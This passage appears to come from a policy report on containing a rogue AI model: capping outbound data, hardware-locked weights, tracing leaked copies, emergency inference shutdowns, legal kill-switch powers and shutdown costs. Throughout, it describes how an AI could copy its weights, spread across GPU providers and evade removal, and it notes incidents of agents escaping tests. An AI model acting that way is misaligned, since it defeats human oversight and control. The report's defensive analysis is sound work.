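Whether 93 days is enough depends on how quickly the developer notices. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs about eight weeks before the company connected its models to the Hugging Face intrusion. In that time, a thief sending 1 megabit per second could move 60% of the full file, or all of the 4-bit version. Anthropic's January incident came to light in August, and that gap is long enough to move about two full copies. These figures assume that the thief has the whole link, but legitimate output needs most of it. Using only a tenth of the link, a thief would need two and a half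 years to move the full file.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to tolerate, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate use. Each view makes sense for some models. Researchers who use a model inside the building may need to send out very little, so 1 megabit per second could be plenty. But a commercial service that generates a trillion tokens a day sends out 4 TB of text, and its weights would equal only a quarter of that.

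Developers can narrow this gap. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. Developers could also compress the answers, since text compresses much better than weights, and then lower the cap without cutting off any users. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* goes further and proposes letting the strongest model send only a limited number of bits, in answer to questions from a weaker model that writes the full reply. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends letting a message out only if it matches an incoming request. A rogue model would then need someone outside to keep asking it for pieces of the weights. According to the same paper, Anthropic already limits outbound data.

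*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out that the cap must apply to every outbound connection from every place that stores the weights. One uncapped site would make the caps at the other sites nearly pointless, so the cap must also cover backups and, for a company like OpenAI, the data centers of cloud partners that run its models for their own customers.

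A cap also can't stop customers from learning from the model's answers. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites research in which attackers used a model's API to recover approximate weights or details of its design, and notes that distillation might reproduce a model's abilities. This is a serious problem for a company protecting its technology but less serious for containment, because a distilled model might not share the original's goals. Limits on outbound data also do nothing about an unauthorized copy that stays inside the building.

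### After a leak to a few places

RAND does not cover how to limit the harm once weights have escaped, though by 2024 it had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral. A rogue model might prefer to keep its weights private, since anyone who downloads them can study them for weaknesses. But it could also publish them to make removal hopeless.

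While there are only a few copies, investigators can trace them. The developer's network logs should show which machine received the weights. That machine's owner can then disconnect it and check its outbound traffic for another transfer of several hundred gigabytes, which would point to the next host. The owner should do this before deleting anything, and should give investigators an encrypted copy of the weights so they can test the model. Searching for the hash of the weights file is quick, but it finds only exact copies.

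Removal works if investigators clear hosts faster than the model finds new ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that investigators take six days on average to find and clear a host, and the model spreads from each host to a new one every eight days. Each host then leads to 0.75 others, so a leak to five places ends after reaching about 20 hosts in total. If the model spreads every four days instead, each host leads to 1.5 others and the number keeps growing. Investigators who take twice as long to reach each owner may therefore fail to contain a leak they could otherwise have stopped.

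Limits on outbound data would help here too. If GPU rental companies capped new customers at 10 megabits per second, a copy of the model would need more than nine days to send its weights to another host, longer than the six days investigators need in this example. Customers who needed to move large files could ask for a higher limit. The cap would fail if the model kept a spare copy of its weights on a storage service with no cap and sent new copies from there. Investigators therefore need to search storage companies as well as the owners of AI chips.

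### Models locked to particular hardware

A developer could also try to make stolen weights useless by tying them to its own chips. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) tests two ways of doing this.

A soft lock lets the model run on unauthorized chips, but badly. Engineers often shrink a model by deleting some of its weights or storing them with fewer bits, and chips differ in which of these formats they run efficiently. Clifford and colleagues trained models further so that they worked normally in one format and failed in another. One image classifier kept 93% accuracy in the authorized format but fell to 10% in the other, which is the accuracy of random guessing among ten categories. The method failed when both formats used 8 bits.

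A thief can get around a soft lock by imitating the authorized format in software. In tests on a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, this cut the speed roughly in half. At half speed, running a thousand copies of the illustrative model would take 500 chips instead of 250, which would add expense but do little to stop the thief. A thief with suitable data can also retrain the model. In some tests, this restored most of the lost accuracy after about five passes through the data, though in others the model never fully recovered. Sometimes adding random noise to the weights was enough to undo much of the damage.

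A hard lock scrambles the weights with a key derived from the chip's physical behavior. One version counts the clock cycles a chip takes to add numbers repeatedly. It allows at most about a million keys, and chips of the same design tend to give the same count, so a thief could rent a chip of the right type. A stronger version uses the pattern in which a chip's memory settles when it powers on, and can tie a model to a single chip. Clifford and colleagues rate this lock as infeasible to break without the chip.

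Their locks are designed to stop a thief who has the weights but not the authorized chip. A rogue model in its developer's data center is already running on the authorized chips, where the weights are unscrambled in memory. If it can read that memory, it can copy the usable weights. Preventing this requires the same chip features that Thiergart and colleagues want, which current products lack.

There is also little evidence on how well hard locks work for large models. Clifford and colleagues tested theirs on a model with just over 10 million parameters, about a hundred-thousandth of the illustrative model's size. They state that none of their methods provides security on its own. Barnett and colleagues gave hardware-specific models their lowest readiness rating and weight security in general a medium one. For now, hard locks look most useful for backups and files in transit, because a thief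 would get only the scrambled version.

### Once the weights are public

RAND leaves public models out of its scheme because securing one copy has no value when anyone can download another. Taking a public model's weights off websites would only make them harder for new users to find.

A company can download an open-weight model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. In a joint November 2026 report on Chinese open-weight models, the chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party described these adapted models as far harder to trace than physical equipment. They cited Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as American companies that use Chinese models.

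The chairs write that replacing AI models "can take months of work". Much of that time probably goes into finding and testing a substitute, since a company willing to break its own product could delete the file the same day. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairs warn removing the models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. But the chairs' foreword gives that estimate for foreign technology in general, based on the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, whose network equipment Congress spent $5 billion to replace.

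Even so, the estimate is discouraging for containment. It describes lawful companies that would cooperate, whereas a rogue copy of the same model could be on a server without the owner's knowledge. The chairs worried about dependence on China and did not consider how to find such a copy.

In July 2026, some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic's chief executive opposed the idea in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026), calling open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. A ban on one dangerous model would help somewhat with containment, because once lawful users had stopped running it, an inspector who found it on a server would have a reason to investigate. But lawful users would need months to stop, unless companies accepted broken products, and users in countries without a ban could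 keep running it.

Withholding weights is therefore much more effective than trying to recall them, although the benefit may not last. The chairs report that in September 2026 an American developer judged the newest open model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, to be about as good at building complete cyberattacks as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Secrecy had delayed public access to this level of hacking skill by about five months. Withholding a rogue model's weights has a more lasting benefit, because another company's model with the same skills would not necessarily share the rogue model's goals.

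### The US export control on weights

The United States briefly had an export control on weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created an export control classification, ECCN 4E091, for certain model weights. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and according to Morrison Foerster, it formally removed the classification through a new rule on November 19, 2026. The new rule also introduced the license requirement for remote access to chips.

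Even with enforcement, 4E091 would have done little against a rogue model. Export licensing works on companies that know what they are sending abroad and want to stay within the law, so it would not stop a model from copying itself to a foreign server. The control might have let prosecutors charge a person who helped the model, and given developers another reason to guard their weights.

Export law had a much larger effect on a model whose developer still held the weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. The order would have had no effect on a stolen copy running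 elsewhere, and no company could have carried it out if the weights had been public.

### When to work on weights and when on compute

These differences suggest that most of the effort should go into controlling the weights as long as someone can name every place that holds them. Once nobody can, most of it should go into controlling compute, and weight controls should focus on models that have not yet leaked.

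The right time to switch will rarely be obvious. Officials would be justified in switching if investigators are finding new hosts faster than they can clear old ones, or if the file has appeared somewhere anyone can download it. Until then, officials should both chase copies and control chips, because the hosts run on someone's chips and the owners may notice the model first. After the switch, chasing individual copies can still shut down a large deployment, but it can no longer eliminate the model.

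Ord claims that inference scaling "somewhat" reduces the value of securing weights. This is a good test of the rule, because it might mean that compute deserves priority from the start. At the 2024 prices Heim and Koessler used, the illustrative model would cost about $6.3 million to train, and a thousand copies would cost about $6,000 a day to run. Stealing the weights therefore saves enough to run those copies for almost three years. If every task needed 100 times as much inference, the same work would cost $600,000 a day, and the savings would cover only about ten days.

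That argument is strong for a thief who wants cheap AI and could pay for another model instead. A rogue model can't substitute another model for itself, because it can't run anywhere without its own weights, however many chips it controls. Keeping the weights from getting out would still stop it completely, so the first half of the rule holds.

The case for controlling compute after a leak is stronger when inference needs a lot of it. If inference took a hundred times more compute, work that now takes 250 chips would take 25,000, and very few suppliers could provide that many without noticing. Officials could then stop searching for stray copies sooner. They shouldn't count on this, though, because OpenAI's recent pre-training results suggest that the weights are still improving.

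## Cutting off inference in an emergency

Registers, customer checks and approved-model lists take years to build. Officials who learn that a rogue model is running therefore have to rely on existing ways to cut off inference and decide how many of them to use. A targeted cut-off stops identified accounts, machines or sites, while a broad shutdown stops most AI inference in a region or worldwide.

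*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a simple off switch works only if someone finds the danger in time, knows where it is and can stop it without creating a greater hazard. Narrow measures depend mostly on knowing where the model is. Broad measures can be used when nobody knows its location, but they make it much harder to avoid creating a greater hazard.

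### From one account to the power supply

| Measure | What the official must know first | Who can act | Likely speed | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend accounts | Which accounts or keys the model uses | The API provider or GPU cloud | Minutes to hours | Similar work resumes under other accounts |
| Isolate a cluster | Roughly which machines it is on | The developer, or the company that owns the machines | Minutes to hours | Canceled credentials still work; unexplained chip use appears in other clusters |
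| Close a site or cloud region | Which site or region | The operator or its landlord | Hours | The model's activity continues from elsewhere |
| Deny compute across providers | How a provider could recognize the model or its customer | Each provider separately | Hours for the largest, days for the rest | Investigators find new hosts faster than they clear old ones |
| Cut networks | Which links matter and who else needs them | Network operators, probably on a government's order | Hours to days | Activity continues outside the cut; responders lose touch with each other |
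| Cut power | Which sites, and what else shares their supply | The site operator or the electricity company | Minutes at a prepared site, much longer for a region | Sites still draw power; activity continues elsewhere |

Most of these speeds are rough judgments, because nobody has had to take the broader steps against a rogue model. A developer can probably take the first step, which is to stop selling access to the model worldwide, within hours. There is some evidence for this from the June 2026 export order, after which Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 offline, according to an Axios report cited in *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026).

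The owner of a machine can also act before anyone knows who is responsible for an attack. Perez recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. An official who had to identify the source before asking for a disconnection would have waited those four days.

Inside a data center, isolating the model is usually a better first step than deleting it or cutting the power. Disconnecting a cluster from outside networks stops the model from acting on anyone else and preserves the logs and the contents of memory for investigators. Staff can isolate more machines than necessary and reconnect the clean ones later. If they can't tell which machines are involved, they can close the whole site, though everyone else who uses it will lose access. Barnett and colleagues describe shutdown as relatively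 straightforward technically while AI systems are confined to data centers. They say the first step is to find out which hardware the model is on.

Denying compute across providers means sending every provider a list of identifiers to look for, such as account names, payment details, network addresses and the hash of the model's weights. A broader approach is to tell providers to stop all inference for customers they cannot identify, which requires less information about the model but affects many more people.

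The official can take the measures in the table out of order. Cutting power to one building is narrower than cutting a region's networks, and it may come much earlier. An order to cut power should go to the site's operator as well as the electricity company, because data centers usually have backup generators. If logs show that the weights have already left a cluster, the official should isolate the cluster and alert other providers at the same time.

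### Accidents and adversaries

Gruetzemacher sorts emergency measures into three classes by how much critical infrastructure they interrupt. Class 0 covers anything up to the closure of a single facility. Class 1 includes closing cloud regions, denying compute more widely, disrupting networks and disabling autonomous robots. Class 2 is the widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power. Gruetzemacher expects Class 2 measures to affect billions of people by disrupting medical, food and water supplies, and would reserve them for when humanity is about to lose control of its future. A class of measures becomes justified when the incident does about as much damage as the measures would.

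The framework also separates accidents from adversaries. In an accident, AI systems might interact too fast for people to supervise, without any of them working against human control. Gruetzemacher would handle this with circuit-breakers, which are pre-installed automatic cut-offs that can be reset quickly. Stock exchanges halt trading this way when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading goes outside its limits. Against an adversary, a model that deliberately resists control, people would authorize each step and keep it in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. More severe measures would need approval from a higher level of government. Gruetzemacher thinks circuit-breakers face little enough political resistance to install now, while preparing for escalation requires national-security authority.

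This distinction is useful for planning but hard to apply in the first hours. Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of the framework and acknowledges that it does not explain how to tell the two kinds of incident apart. Even Anthropic revised its explanation of its own test incidents between July and September. It would be safer to use the same automatic isolation for both kinds and require a person to rule out an adversary before lifting the isolation.

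Gruetzemacher expects containment to become much harder beyond a single data center. An incident that can't be contained at one facility probably involves many agents working together or copies in many places, so a response that closes exactly two or three data centers is unlikely. This judgment isn't based on data, and Gruetzemacher's framework includes an exception for a short period just after a capable model escapes, when it still depends on a few identifiable machines. Responders who act then might have only a handful of sites to deal with, which is a strong reason to prepare for calling several providers at once.

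The framework is less convincing on automatic triggers. Gruetzemacher argues that they are generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would be so destructive, but also suggests that a Class 2 shutdown might need to happen by default if nobody can reach the people in charge. A storm or a failed telephone exchange could also cut those people off, so this default could cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

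Containment only stops the model from operating freely. If officials restore service before removing the threat, they are roughly back where they started. After an accident, removal may be as simple as disabling the channel that let the agents coordinate. With an adversary, it could take much longer, and the containment measures do damage the whole time. Gruetzemacher proposes restarting data centers in a "safe mode" for checks before they resume normal work. The surest method is to keep some restrictions indefinitely or replace the equipment, but few governments would choose it unless the incident had already been devastating.

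### Three global options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, considers the worst case, in which an AI is spreading worldwide and poses an imminent threat to the US government and to people everywhere. It covers only measures that might work globally and that the United States could conceivably carry out quickly on its own, so it leaves out cutting power to data centers and dividing up networks.

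The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, creating an electromagnetic pulse that would damage electronics on the ground. Nobody can predict how much equipment this would disable, because buildings shield their contents and large computing facilities may be better shielded than most. The pulse could also cripple the electricity and communications that people would need to keep fighting the AI, and other nuclear powers might mistake it for a first strike. Vermeer thinks responders who know where the targets are would probably do better to cut power to a group of data centers or a region.

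Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and coordinate. But engineers designed the internet to keep working when parts of it fail, and no government controls enough of it to turn it off. The United States would need many organizations, including foreign ones, to act at the same time. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and responders would then have to remove it without the internet.

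The third option is to release specialized AI tools. One kind would spread through computers and use up the capacity the rogue AI needs, and another, a "hunter/killer" AI, would find and remove it. Vermeer rates these tools as more likely to work than the other two options, but they don't exist yet. A tool restricted enough to stay under human control might be too weak to beat an unrestricted opponent, although the tool could use whole data centers. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed the study before publication, would use such tools only to remove a model that other measures have already contained, because the tools can't immediately cut a model off from the infrastructure it needs.

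Vermeer concludes that none of the three measures is dependable, even in combination with the others, and that governments should focus on prevention and on arranging coordinated responses in advance. The study considers only what one country could do alone and at short notice, which excludes most of the better measures. It is therefore strong evidence against relying on a single global switch, but weak evidence about what cooperating governments and providers could achieve.

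### A rehearsal in Washington terms

RAND has also tested how officials might behave. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises in which participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack and spread through systems worldwide.

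The participants spent much of the first half trying to determine who was responsible, because the possible answers called for incompatible responses. An attack by China might have required military preparations against China, while a rogue AI would have required China's help in locking down networks. They identified some steps worth taking whoever was responsible, including isolating data centers that might be compromised and strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure.

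The groups also wanted to shut down the affected machines but doubted that the government could do so selectively. They had no list of what to unplug first and fell back on the government's general list of critical infrastructure sectors. They didn't know what side effects a shutdown would have or how to coordinate one with the companies that make and run the systems. Every group wanted a back channel to China set up before the crisis. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised ordinary communications, so responders would need a separate secure system. In the second half, every group wanted to strike back at the agents but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

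The exercises are a better guide to missing preparations than to what a real council would decide. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. Smith and colleagues also told participants who or what was responsible after a week of game time, while a real investigation might take much longer or never reach a firm conclusion. But the missing lists, contacts and plans would matter regardless of who took part.

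### Who can order a data center to stop

The United States has no federal law designed for cutting off inference in an emergency. Perez finds that Congress has not created a system for stopping AI, that a June 2026 executive order does not say who may halt a deployed model, and that state AI laws do not give officials that power. The government called its order to Anthropic an export-control directive but published neither the text nor its legal basis. OpenAI delayed another model at the government's request under a voluntary agreement. Neither an export-control directive nor a voluntary agreement would help much with an American GPU rental company unknowingly hosting a stolen model, though such a company would probably cooperate if asked. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close facilities for wire communication after proclaiming a war or a threat of war, but it is unsettled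 whether a data center would count as such a facility.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill Representative Lieu introduced in the U.S. Congress on July 23, would fill part of the gap. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to suspend accounts, stop inference or shut a model down after an incident. Incidents include a model gaining unauthorized access to its own weights, even if nobody has been hurt. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, and refusing to comply could cost it up to $20 million a day. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, which is sensible in an emergency.

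Once a model has escaped, the bill targets the wrong party. It initially covers companies that offer an expensive AI system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A small GPU cloud provider that doesn't know what it is hosting would fall outside that definition, though the department could revise the definition each year. The order can also come only after an incident, and the bill excludes structured testing. A developer might argue that this exclusion covers an escape from a test, like the one in July.

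The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems with a stop button or something similar. Article 93 of the Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. The NIS2 cybersecurity directive is more promising for a copy on someone else's server, because national authorities can give large cloud and data center companies binding instructions to prevent or remedy an incident. The directive doesn't specifically mention closing a site, so a company could dispute whether the power extends that far. The power also generally belongs to the country where the company has its main establishment, so officials elsewhere in the EU may have to go through that country.

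The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows ministers to make temporary emergency regulations that prohibit specified activities, a power that is probably broad enough to close a data center. More specific powers have been proposed during debate on a cybersecurity bill. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026) records a February proposal to let ministers order regulated companies to disable hardware or software for national security. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) contains a June proposal for "last-resort" powers to shut down data centers or the AI systems in them. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that peers were still asking for an AI kill switch in September. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the government's own October clause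 would let it inspect AI companies and test their platforms.

The June proposal is the most practical of these texts because it would require data centers to install the necessary equipment, maintain secure channels to the minister and hold regular exercises. But the minister could use the power only if the emergency involved an AI system available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. A hidden copy of a rogue model on a rented server is available to neither, so the minister might lack the power when it is most needed. Deleting that condition would solve the problem.

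China's Cybersecurity Law, as enacted in 2016, explicitly allows the authorities to temporarily restrict network communications in a particular region during a major security incident, if the State Council approves. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also let regulators order a provider to suspend a public service after serious violations. As in Europe, this suspension power applies to a company offering a model and would be harder to use against a copy that nobody is offering.

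Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve and when operation could resume. Perez would give governments emergency authority over infrastructure, and that authority would cover the owners of machines as well as AI developers.

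### Before the emergency

Governments and companies need to have these in place before an incident:

- Contacts: a person to reach at any hour at each provider, its landlord, its network operator and its electricity company. They need a channel that works without the internet, and a way to check that an order is genuine.
- Authority: a written decision on who can order each measure, what evidence they need, who takes over if they are unreachable and how a company can appeal.
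- Tested switches: controls that can isolate one cluster without closing the building, on a system separate from the one the cluster uses.
- A safe default: what happens if the cut-off mechanism itself fails or someone tampers with it.
- Drills: exercises in which staff actually disconnect machines, preserve the evidence and restart.

Legal authority to cut off inference would achieve little without a working way to do it. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. In incidents that involved agents and where a stop had been possible, people mostly lacked the technical capacity to carry it out.

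Gruetzemacher recommends disconnection as the safe default. Applying this default to whole sites could be expensive. There are about 1,300 hyperscale data centers, and if each had a cut-off that tripped wrongly once in ten years, one of them would close every three days on average. The default should therefore apply to the smallest unit that contains the danger, such as one cluster's link to the outside world.

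Drills matter because people often fail to use a switch that is right in front of them. Perez describes a man caught in a Boston-area escalator in February 2026. Passengers walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. A data center technician deciding whether to disconnect a major customer faces a much less obvious danger and has much more to lose by being wrong. Regular practice and a promise not to punish honest false alarms would make that decision easier.

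### The same model in one cluster and at sixteen providers

Suppose the illustrative 1-trillion-parameter model has started an unmonitored copy of itself in its developer's research cluster. At 2 p.m., staff notice that sixteen chips are running undeclared work.

1. They suspend the account that started the job. The work continues under another account, so this measure has failed.
2. They call the cloud company that owns the machines. By 2:40 it has disconnected the cluster from all outside networks.
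3. They save the logs and memory, then stop the jobs on one group of servers after another. If they still can't find the copy by evening, they close the site.
4. They check whether the weights got out. A transfer of such a large file should be visible in the traffic records. If there is none, they reinstall the software, replace every credential and restart the cluster under observation.

The developer and its landlord can do all this without a government order. It interrupts one company's research for perhaps a few days.

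Suppose the weights escaped months ago, and about a thousand copies of the model are running on 250 rented chips. The chips are divided among sixteen providers, with two servers at each. One provider discovers the model on its servers and calls an official.

1. The provider suspends the account and isolates the two servers. About fifteen-sixteenths of the copies are still running.
2. Closing the provider's whole site would hurt its other customers and do nothing about the other fifteen hosts, so the official skips this step.
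3. The official sends the account details and the hash of the weights to all 323 GPU clouds on the market. Ten people making 20-minute phone calls would need about eleven hours, even if everyone answered. A message over a prepared channel would take minutes.
4. The providers search. If each host has a 90% chance of finding and removing its copy, the official should expect one or two hosts to remain, running about 100 copies. The chance of clearing all sixteen is only 19%. At 99% per host, it rises to 85%.

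These figures assume that the model doesn't rent new machines during the search, so providers should also pause large orders from new customers. Even then, the official will probably stop most of the copies but not be sure of having stopped them all.

A broad shutdown would be a poor next step. Stopping all inference at Google, Microsoft and Amazon would remove about half the world's AI capacity, but might not remove any of the remaining copies, which are probably at providers that searched badly or didn't answer. The official would do better to pursue those providers first, by asking their landlords to cut power to particular buildings or asking their network operators to disconnect them. A broader order would make more sense if the number of hosts began to rise again.

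## What a broad inference shutdown costs and whether anyone would order it

An official who has tried the narrower cut-offs and still sees the model's activity spreading may consider stopping most AI inference in a region or worldwide. Nobody has done this, so any estimate of the cost is rough. The cost would consist of AI companies' lost sales, stalled work at their customers, failures in services that depend on AI, and recovery afterwards.

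### Lost sales and stalled work

Lost sales are the easiest cost to estimate. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $110 million a day. *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (金融界, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter at about $17 billion, which brings the two companies' total to $293 million a day. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

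This is a low estimate of the total cost, because a service is usually worth more to customers than its price, and they lose that extra value too when it stops.

How much work a shutdown would stall depends on how far firms rely on AI, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The Economic Innovation Group (2026) finds that adoption is highest in information, finance and professional services, and lowest in mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) reports that almost a quarter of companies already using AI told the consulting firm Deloitte that they use agents at least moderately. A shutdown would therefore stop nearly all work in some offices, while work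 on most building sites would continue.

The gains firms would lose also look modest so far. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, calls the signs of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large". About 750 executives surveyed by the Atlanta Fed reported larger gains than researchers could find in measures such as revenue (Fortune, 2026). US productivity growth rose from 1.3% a year in 2013–2019 to 2.4% since 2022, but CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the data are too thin to credit AI with the rise.

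Small productivity gains from AI make it less likely that a shutdown would wreck the economy, but suddenly losing a tool can cost much more than the tool had added. Suppose a company replaces its help desk staff with AI agents and saves very little money. Its measured productivity hardly changes, but if the agents stop after the staff have left, the company has nobody to answer calls.

### What past outages cost

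On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates the direct loss to the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. The average loss per company was $44 million, with industry averages ranging from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. Parametrix expected insurance to cover no more than 10% to 20% of the total. If insurance covered a similar share of losses from an inference shutdown, most customers would bear their own losses and would probably ask the government for compensation.

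The failure of Amazon's largest cloud region on October 20, 2025 cost US companies $500 million to $650 million, according to Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025). The outage had a severe phase of about 2.6 hours and a patchier one of 7.5 hours. The severe phase came at night in the United States, which limited the damage there, according to Zywave (2025). Zywave also cites a Moody's analysis of more than 570 service providers, which found that only 38% were running again within five hours. Some customers who had spread their systems over several regions still lost service because many of Amazon's global services depend on that one region for functions such as logging in, according to Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage*. An official who closes one site could cause failures at others in the same way.

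The closest thing to a broad inference shutdown so far happened on September 3, 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems on the same morning. *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that some Grok services were disrupted for about three and a half hours. According to the times given in *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), from the Slovenian magazine Monitor, Claude's problems lasted nearly three hours and ChatGPT's just over two. The magazine remarked that, surprisingly, the world did not stop.

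That is mildly reassuring, but the outages affected only some users, and people can postpone a morning's work much more easily than two weeks' work. Firms may be getting used to short interruptions. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) describes an analysis of user complaints about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. Days on which complaints about one of these services exceeded ten times its usual level rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude.

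### A ten-day estimate

Furman puts data center investment at about 2.5% of US GDP, or $840 billion a year, which implies total US output of about $92 billion a day. The table uses that daily figure for a ten-day shutdown. The 2% share of stalled work and the two days of recovery are invented.

| Part of the cost | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | OpenAI and Anthropic earn nothing | $2.9 billion |
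| Stalled work | 2% of US output stops | $18.4 billion |
| Failures in dependent services | One loss the size of CrowdStrike's | $5.4 billion |
| Recovery | Two more days of stalled work | $3.7 billion |
| Total | | About $30 billion |

The total counts some losses twice, because customers who can't use a service often don't pay for it either. It also leaves out losses from other AI companies and from stalled work outside the United States, which would probably matter more than the double counting. As a rough check, ten days of losses at the hourly rate of the Amazon outage would come to $12 billion to $16 billion.

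The total cost depends most on how much work stalls. If 0.5% of output stops, the total falls to about $14 billion, and if 10% stops, it rises to about $119 billion. A government could narrow this range fairly cheaply by asking large employers which jobs would stop on the first day without AI and which would stop on the fifth. It would have to repeat the survey every year because dependence on AI is growing.

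Investors' reaction could cost more than everything in the table. Furman estimates that if the data center boom ended and the associated stock market gains disappeared, US growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the next year, "nothing resembling a recession". Half a percent of annual output is about $170 billion. But news of an uncontrolled AI model might cause a similar loss without any shutdown, so the full amount shouldn't be counted as a cost of the order.

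All these figures assume that AI inference stops while ordinary computing continues. If operators can't separate the two and have to shut down whole cloud regions, payment systems and hospital record systems may stop as well. Gruetzemacher warns that days-long disruptions to digital infrastructure could cause enormous supply-chain shocks.

### When the shutdown is worth ordering

Let C be the cost of the shutdown, L the loss from the catastrophe it is meant to prevent, e the chance that the shutdown works, and p the probability of the catastrophe if nobody acts. The official pays C for certain and avoids an expected loss of p × e × L. The order is worth giving when

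p > C / (e × L)

With illustrative values of $30 billion for C, 0.5 for e and $3 trillion for L, the threshold is 30 / (0.5 × 3,000), or 2%. The table shows the threshold when one value changes at a time.

| Change | Probability needed |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| The shutdown costs $10 billion | 0.7% |
| The shutdown costs $120 billion | 8% |
| It has a 90% chance of working | 1.1% |
| It has a 10% chance of working | 10% |
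| The catastrophe would cost $300 billion | 20% |
| The catastrophe would cost $30 trillion | 0.2% |

Gruetzemacher's threshold compares the damage from the incident with the damage from the measure, but it leaves out the chance that the measure fails. If a shutdown has only a one-in-ten chance of working, the expected damage from the incident must be ten times as large to justify it as it would be if the shutdown were certain to work.

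Following the rule can easily lead to too many shutdowns. If L includes the survival of humanity, someone can choose a value so large that any rumor justifies a shutdown. If L is $3 quadrillion, the threshold falls to 0.002%. Alarms that weak might come every week, and a ten-day shutdown for each would keep AI off permanently.

The rule also compares a shutdown with doing nothing, although officials will usually have a narrower option. Suppose a targeted cut-off costs $100 million and has a 40% chance of working, against 50% for the broad shutdown. The broad shutdown then costs $29.9 billion more but is only ten percentage points more likely to work, which raises the threshold from 2% to about 10%. This comparison is more useful, and it shows why officials should nearly always try the targeted cut-off first. The broad shutdown becomes attractive when the targeted cut-off has failed or clearly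 can't work.

### Why officials would probably wait

If the evidence points to a 3% chance of catastrophe and there is no useful narrower option, officials following the rule would order a shutdown. Shutdowns for 100 such alarms would cost $3 trillion and avoid an expected $4.5 trillion in losses. But 97 of them would be unnecessary, and the other three would prevent one or two catastrophes. Almost every official who followed the rule would have to explain a needless loss of $30 billion, and even an official who had prevented a catastrophe might struggle to prove it.

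Doubt about whether the shutdown would work adds to the reluctance to order it. If its chance of working could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, with an average of 50%, the rule uses the average, and the threshold stays at a 2% probability of catastrophe. A cautious official may assume the 10% chance instead and wait until the probability of catastrophe also reaches 10%. If one adviser stresses false alarms and another stresses the shutdown's weaknesses, both can be right, and together they can delay it until the harm is obvious.

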